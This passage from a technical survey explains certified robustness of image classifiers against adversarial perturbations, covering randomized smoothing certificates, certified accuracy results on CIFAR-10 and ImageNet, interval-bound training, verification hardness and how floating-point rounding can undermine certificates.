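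To prove it, suppose an attacker moves x by a distance δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the winning label loses votes. It loses the most if f gives that label to exactly those points that the move makes relatively less likely. These are the points farthest back along the direction of the move, so they form a half-space. In that worst case, the winning share falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

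which is still above one half as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

R is the largest distance we can certify from p alone, because f could be that worst-case classifier. If f has a single flat boundary, R is exactly the distance from x to that boundary.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower limit for its share. Suppose all 100,000 votes go to the correct label. If p were below 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, a unanimous vote would have a probability of less than 0.1%. We can therefore be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.5,

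R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.9.

For CIFAR-10-sized images, this covers every change within the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255, since such changes have an l2 norm of at most about 1.7.

A unanimous vote gives the largest distance that 100,000 copies can certify at this noise level, so even a constant classifier cannot do better. If 1,000 of the votes go to other labels, the certified distance drops to about 1.1. Using a million copies raises the maximum only to 2.2.

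The 99.9% confidence applies to each input separately, so the procedure could issue as many as ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Lowering the allowed error probability to one in a million reduces the distance in the example only slightly, from 1.9 to 1.8.

### From measure to distance

Smoothing removes errors confined to a null set, because a point perturbed by noise with a density almost surely lands outside that set. If f is the earlier classifier that wrongly outputs "dog" at points whose coordinates are all rational, the smoothed classifier g outputs "cat" at every point, including the rational ones, and the adversarial risk falls from 1 to 0.

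Smoothing can also remove mistakes that have positive volume. Suppose the classifier errs on strips 0.0001 wide and 0.01 apart in one colour value, and the strips continue beyond the cube, since noise can push values outside it. Every input is then within 0.005 of a mistake, but at σ = 0.5 the strips get only about 1% of the votes for any input, so g never makes a mistake.

The theorem uses the measure of a set, relative to one input, to give a distance within which no attack exists. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as converting a probabilistic statement into a deterministic one. The conversion is certain once p is known, so only the estimate of p depends on chance.

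Smoothing is also a form of the Lipschitz method. According to later work that Cohen and colleagues cite, Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any f. This transformed share is Φ⁻¹(p) at x and zero where the label has half the votes. Dividing the difference by the maximum slope, 1/σ, gives a lower bound on the distance between those points, which is again σΦ⁻¹(p).

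*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that the half-spaces in the proof also appear in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, on which many of the impossibility results depend. Suppose f mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of x, with σ = 0.5. The isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of those copies are within 1.16 of a point that f mislabels, while the smoothing theorem implies that no change to x shorter than 1.16 can alter g's label for x.

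Both results use the distance σΦ⁻¹(0.99), but the attacker has different powers in each. In the isoperimetric result, the attacker sees each noisy copy and can move it toward its nearest mistake. Against g, the attacker must choose one change before the noise is added, and that change moves every copy in the same direction. Most copies can be close to a mistake even though no single short change turns most of them into mistakes.

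### Can noise certify what it cannot detect?

Sutton and colleagues object that methods that use random noise to detect or defend against attacks need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, because only an exponentially small share of random changes crosses a nearby flat boundary.

This objection is sound when noise is used to test the original network f. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of x all get the same label, f may still have an adversarial example very close to x. But a smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f, and it does not depend on any noisy copy reaching an adversarial example.

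The noise is also much longer than in their calculation, where its length is a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary. Smoothing instead fixes the noise level σ for each value, so the length grows like σ√n. At CIFAR-10 size with σ = 0.5, the length is about 27.7, or half the diagonal of the cube. If f has a flat boundary 0.25 from the image, about 31% of the noisy copies cross it. The vote then gives a correct certificate for slightly less than 0.25.

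A certificate for g implies little about f, as an extreme case shows. Suppose f mislabels a CIFAR-10 image and every point within distance 20 of it, but labels all other points correctly. With σ = 0.5, nearly all noisy copies are between 26 and 30 away from the image, so almost every vote is correct. The voting classifier g therefore labels the image correctly and can have a certificate for distance 1.9, even though f mislabels the unperturbed image.

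Anyone who wants the protection must therefore use the voting classifier for every new image. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies, but 0.15 seconds to label one with 100 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of the sampling with direct calculation and reports that this cuts the work of certification nearly tenfold.

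The voting procedure returns no label when the vote is too close. At a noise level of 0.25, this happened for 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and for 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly shorter than the certified distance, which may bring the vote close to a tie. The certificate limits the chance of a wrong label but does not prevent the procedure from returning no label.

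Smoothing also requires f to recognise very noisy images, which it does not learn to do in ordinary training, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with the same level of noise as smoothing uses. They found that heavier noise allowed certificates to cover larger distances but left fewer images with a certificate at short distances.

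## How many images can be certified, and what limits the number?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that receive both a correct label and a certificate. On CIFAR-10, the best classifiers reach just over 70% for l2 changes of up to 0.5. For l-infinity changes, the figure is about 65% at a limit of 2/255 and 40% at the usual 8/255. On ImageNet, it is about 74% for l2 changes of up to 0.5, measured on only 100 images. Overlapping classes, the certification method, computing time and rounding can all lower certified accuracy, and the certification method seems to be the main obstacle at 8/255.

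### What the gaps measure

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) obtained the best result at 2/255 by training a ReLU network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher". At 8/255, the best network in De Palma's comparison is SortNet, whose layers cannot increase l-infinity distances.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use randomized smoothing, but clean each noisy copy of an image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. The certificate still holds because the smoothing theorem applies to any base classifier, including one that starts with a denoiser. Hu and colleagues avoid sampling by using networks whose layers cannot increase l2 distances.

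| Images and limit | Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | not given | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | De Palma | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | De Palma | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | not given | 40.4% |
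| ImageNet, l2 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | not given | 74% |
| ImageNet, l2 1 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | not given | 64% |
| ImageNet, l2 1 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | not given | 22.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, l-infinity 1/255 | De Palma | 28.2% | 17.9% | 14.0% |

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) certifies more than 70% of 512 CIFAR-10 images at an l2 distance of 0.5 by using a diffusion model as the classifier itself. Certifying one image this way requires running the model at least ten million times.

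The smoothing results come from small samples. The 74% for ImageNet is based on 100 images, so it could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction. De Palma's figures may be slightly too high because De Palma tuned the training settings on the test images, as is common in the field.

The gaps between the columns mean different things. De Palma's network for 2/255 labels 81.6% of images correctly. Attacks succeed on 10.9% of all images, so those are certainly vulnerable. Another 6.1% survive the attacks but have no certificate, because the verification program either found an adversarial example that the attacks had missed or reached no answer within its limit of ten minutes per image.

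The share of images that are truly safe and correctly labelled therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, as *LiST* (2026) explains. For this network, the adversarial risk is between 29.3% and 35.4%. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also treat accuracy under attack as an upper limit on the accuracy a verifier can certify.

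At 8/255, the two figures for De Palma's network are only 1.3 points apart, so even a perfect verifier could add little. The larger problem is that the network mislabels 45% of images even without an attack. Its adversarially trained teacher classifies 78.2% of images correctly without an attack and 41.6% under attack, but the verifier certified none of the first 500 test images for it. At 2/255, the teacher's certified accuracy was 1.2%. Training a network so that a verifier can certify its predictions lowers its accuracy a lot, but without that training the verifier certifies almost no CIFAR-10 images.

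Other networks do much better under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network is correct on about 94% of images without an attack and about 74% under attack at 8/255. A 2023 network by Wang, Pang and colleagues is correct on about 85% under attack at an l2 distance of 0.5. These figures are only upper limits on the share of images that are safe.

### Overlapping classes

On some data, no classifier can have high certified accuracy. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with centres 4 apart and standard deviation 1 in every direction. The best classifier picks the nearer centre and is right on 97.7% of inputs. Its boundary is flat, so we can calculate every input's distance to it exactly. Even so, its certified accuracy is only 84.1% at distance 1 and 50% at distance 2, and no other classifier does better.

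The best robust classifier may give some inputs the less likely label. Suppose inputs are uniform on a line and label A has probability 60% everywhere except on one stretch of width w, where label B has probability 60%. A classifier that always answers A makes extra errors on a share 0.2w of inputs. One that answers B on the stretch has two boundaries, and every input within the attack distance r of a boundary is vulnerable. These inputs have total length 4r, and the classifier would have been right on 60% of them, so the extra risk is 2.4r. Always answering A is therefore better whenever w is less than 12r.

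Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, build their lower bound on this choice. They compare a classifier's adversarial risk with the lowest possible ordinary error rate. The difference depends on two terms. The first is how far the classifier's ordinary error rate exceeds that minimum, and the second is the probability that both labels occur within the attacker's reach. The difference is at most the sum of these terms and at least half of it. They prove that in the worst case some extra risk remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. But they assume that inputs have positive density throughout the cube, which is not true of photographs.

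It seems doubtful that the data explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is so far below accuracy under attack, although *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap "not merely algorithmic, but fundamentally statistical". Overlap between classes limits how many images are safe, whether or not anyone can prove it. It could account for the difference between 74% accuracy under attack and 40% certified accuracy at 8/255 only if current attacks were missing adversarial examples for about a third of all test images. The search by Zhang and Evans described earlier also suggested that the data allow a robust accuracy of about 82%, although this heuristic estimate does not show that such a classifier can be trained.

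The method Emmanouilidis and colleagues propose does make good use of the data's structure. A pretrained network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of features, and they model each class of features as a normal distribution. If the winning class leads by m, its label cannot change in feature space within a distance of

m / (c + √(c² + λm)).

Here 2c is the steepest rate at which the lead over any rival class changes at that point, and λ measures how much curvature can speed up the loss of that lead. If all classes have the same shape, λ is zero and the formula becomes m/(2c). For two classes, this is the exact distance to a flat boundary. Certifying the image also requires a limit on how much the encoder can stretch distances near it. The certified distance is divided by that limit, so an encoder that stretches distances a lot can make the certificate too small to be useful, even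 if the classes are far apart in feature space.

### Smoothing and l-infinity attacks

In the earlier example, a unanimous vote certified an l2 distance of 1.9. For an image with n values, that distance allows every value to change by up to 1.9/√n at once. This is almost nine brightness levels at CIFAR-10 size but only about 1.2 at ImageNet size.

Changing the noise distribution does not remove this problem. Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved that if the noise in each value is independent and follows the same distribution, the largest l-infinity distance that smoothing can certify shrinks like 1/√n, relative to the noise level. Blum and colleagues (2020) showed that any noise able to certify an l-infinity distance ε for every base classifier must have a typical size of order ε√n in 99% of the values. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derived a similar limit for every method that uses only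 the vote counts, though a method that used more information about the base classifier could exceed it.

Certifying an l∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet-size images requires certifying an l2 radius of 12.2. With normal noise and a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies, the noise's standard deviation σ must be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value.

Some of the picture survives such noise, however. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 32 × 32 one and cuts the noise from 3.2 to 3.2/7, or about 0.46, the level that CIFAR-10 images need for the same certificate. Averaging also never increases the largest change in any value, so a certificate for the small image covers the large one. The barrier therefore limits how much fine detail a smoothed classifier can use, and a task that needs no more detail than a 32 × 32 picture contains is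 no harder to certify at high resolution. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes a related approach and smooths two smaller sub-images separately.

Even for l2 attacks, no single noise level suits all distances. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested an existing CIFAR-10 classifier at several levels. With σ = 0.25, the classifier was correct on 86.6% of images. Its certified accuracy was 57.0% at distance 0.5 but zero at distance 1, because even a unanimous vote over 10,000 noisy copies could certify a distance of only about 0.8. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 19.3% at distance 1 and 2.2% at distance 2.5, but the classifier was correct on only 48.0% of images.

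Sun and colleagues let a second smoothed network choose the noise level for each image. They prove that the final label stays the same within the smaller of two distances, one for the choice of noise level and one for the label itself. After further training, a single classifier certified 45.3% of images at distance 0.5 and 3.1% at 2.5. This is a better compromise across distances, but a classifier with a fixed noise level of σ = 0.25 still certifies more images at 0.5. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

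The denoiser also causes errors, because when it estimates the noise wrongly, it gives the classifier a picture unlike those seen in training. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for noise that leads to especially misleading pictures and train the classifier on those pictures. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at distance 0.5 from 57.0% to 62.8%. Salman and colleagues had already reached 63.4% in 2019 with a method that uses no denoiser. The new method is better at larger distances, reaching 46.6% at distance 1 compared with 39.6% for the 2019 method.

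### Interval bounds

For l-infinity attacks, most certified training uses interval bounds, the crude layer-by-layer ranges described earlier. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval bounds cannot prove. They proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer by constructing, for any radius below 1, a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius. A robust classifier for these points exists, because the regions around them do not overlap.

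Yet Baader, Mirman and Vechev had proved in 2020 that interval bounds can work for any continuous function. Given the function and a tolerance, they construct a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds on every box are within the tolerance of the function's true range there.

The two theorems are compatible because the order of choices differs. In the positive result, the tolerance is fixed first and the network can be as large as necessary to meet it, whereas in the three-point result the network is fixed first and the requirement can then be too strict for it to meet. Neither theorem establishes how well interval bounds work for networks of practical size, or whether training would find the networks that the positive result shows to exist.

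De Palma notes that training with interval bounds, though they are crude, often produces better networks than training with tighter bounds, because interval bounds change more smoothly as the network's weights change. Recent methods therefore train on a mixture of interval bounds and ordinary attacks, then certify the network with a tighter verifier. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 experiments, the interval bounds had a weight of 1% in the mixture at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 50% at 8/255. The bounds are much looser at the larger radius, so training has to put more weight on tightening them.

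Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Shi and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% with interval training in 2021. De Palma's network is half a point better, though its accuracy without an attack is 55.1%, compared with 48.9% for Shi's. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have "fundamental limitations" at this distance. SortNet's 40.4% supports the idea that a different design helps, and De Palma notes that extra generated training images raise SortNet's score further.

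### Larger networks and more data

Brau and colleagues see the gap between formal guarantees and robustness under attack narrowing for networks with built-in limits on how much they stretch distances. These limits also make it hard for the top score to lead the runner-up by the large margin that a long certified distance requires. *LiST* describes a common remedy of rescaling the scores in the training loss and adding an offset.

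Larger networks can also raise certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues used a network with two billion weights to reach 22.4% on ImageNet at an l2 distance of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network. On a subset with 400 classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the number of layers from 32 to 64 raised it from 26.2% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave no further gain, at 26.8%.

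On CIFAR-10, the larger network needed more data. Without extra images, quadrupling the number of weights raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at an l2 distance of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images added to the training set, a network twice that size reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy. A shortage of training images may therefore explain part of the method's apparent limit.

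### Networks that resist verification

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, is NP-hard. These results concern the hardest networks, and training can favour networks that are easy to verify, so they do not limit certified accuracy.

For the networks people use, verification time depends heavily on training. De Palma estimates that verifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 takes about 30 hours for the network trained to be verifiable, and that verifying the 50,000 images in the small version of ImageNet takes about two weeks. The adversarially trained teachers for these two tasks have the same architecture, but the same program certifies almost none of their images within the time limit. With more computing time, it might certify some of the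 images that survive attack.

Another computational limit concerns finding a good network. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) considers learning methods that minimise the error on training data and make no assumption about where the data come from. It shows that, for a large family of tasks, computing a stable and accurate network and verifying that it is one is extremely hard, if possible at all, even though such a network exists within the chosen architecture.

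In *Can We Rely on AI?*, Higham (2023) uses earlier results of this kind to argue, as a lesson for regulators, that goals such as robustness are unachievable in a well-defined mathematical sense. This is reasonable if a rule demands perfect robustness on every task, but too pessimistic if the goal is a stated certified accuracy at a stated distance, which many networks already achieve. Higham also points out that one can avoid an impossibility theorem by making one of its assumptions false, for example by reducing the effective dimension of the data.

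### When rounding breaks a proof

Most certificates ignore rounding, which makes the result of a calculation depend on the order of its operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit floating-point error in verifiers. They found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe distance of inputs that a complete verifier had declared robust. They also built a network that made a verifier based on bounds give wrong answers.

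Smoothing has the same weakness. In 2022, Voráček and Hein gave an example where the standard procedure certifies a distance of 1.26 despite an adversarial example at 0.8. Adding noise to a number and rounding the result can leave traces of the original in the last digits, which a specially built base classifier can detect. In exact arithmetic, small changes to the input cannot change the votes so abruptly. Voráček and Hein also devised a sound version of the procedure for images with a fixed set of brightness levels, and its certificates were very similar to the usual ones on the classifiers they tested.

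Lipschitz certificates can fail because of approximation as well as rounding. Power iteration, a common way to estimate how much a layer stretches distances, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. If it stops at 1.9 when the true value is 2, the certified radius is about 5% too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray showed in 2025 that such implementations are exploitable, and wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) uses their image classifiers to study certificates for networks that run in rounded arithmetic.

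The result can even change between runs on the same input. Graphics processors split a long sum into parts and may add them in a different order each time. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, tested a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs in 64-bit arithmetic. The score should be zero for points exactly on the boundary, but it varied by up to 0.9 billionths in either direction over 1,000 runs, and by up to 3 billionths across all the orderings they simulated.

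An attacker can influence the order without changing the input. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a second program on the same processor and tuned its size until the classifier gave the label they wanted at least 82.7% of the time. This worked only for inputs very near the boundary, and no ordering could change the label of an input 2.4 billionths away. They also found that robustness tests on graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network such as a set of linked papers, can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%. They did not test image classifiers.

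A safety margin repairs the proof. Suppose rounding changes each score by at most e, whatever the order of operations. The computed lead m at the original image may then be too large by 2e, and at the altered image the true lead must exceed 2e to guarantee the computed label. So the certified distance becomes

(m − 4e) / (√2 L),

where L is an upper limit, rounded up, on how much the network stretches distances. With a lead of 1.4, L = 1 and e = 0.0001, the distance falls only from 0.9899 to 0.9897. Images with a comfortable lead lose almost nothing, and those almost on the boundary lose their certificate, as they should.

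Proving a small value for e is the difficult part. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 3,072 products in any order gives an error of at most about 0.0002 times the sum of their absolute values. A proof has to track such errors through every layer. In the 16-bit format that Hu and colleagues use for training, the same worst-case formula gives no useful bound, so a certificate that relies on it needs more precise arithmetic, at least for the sums.
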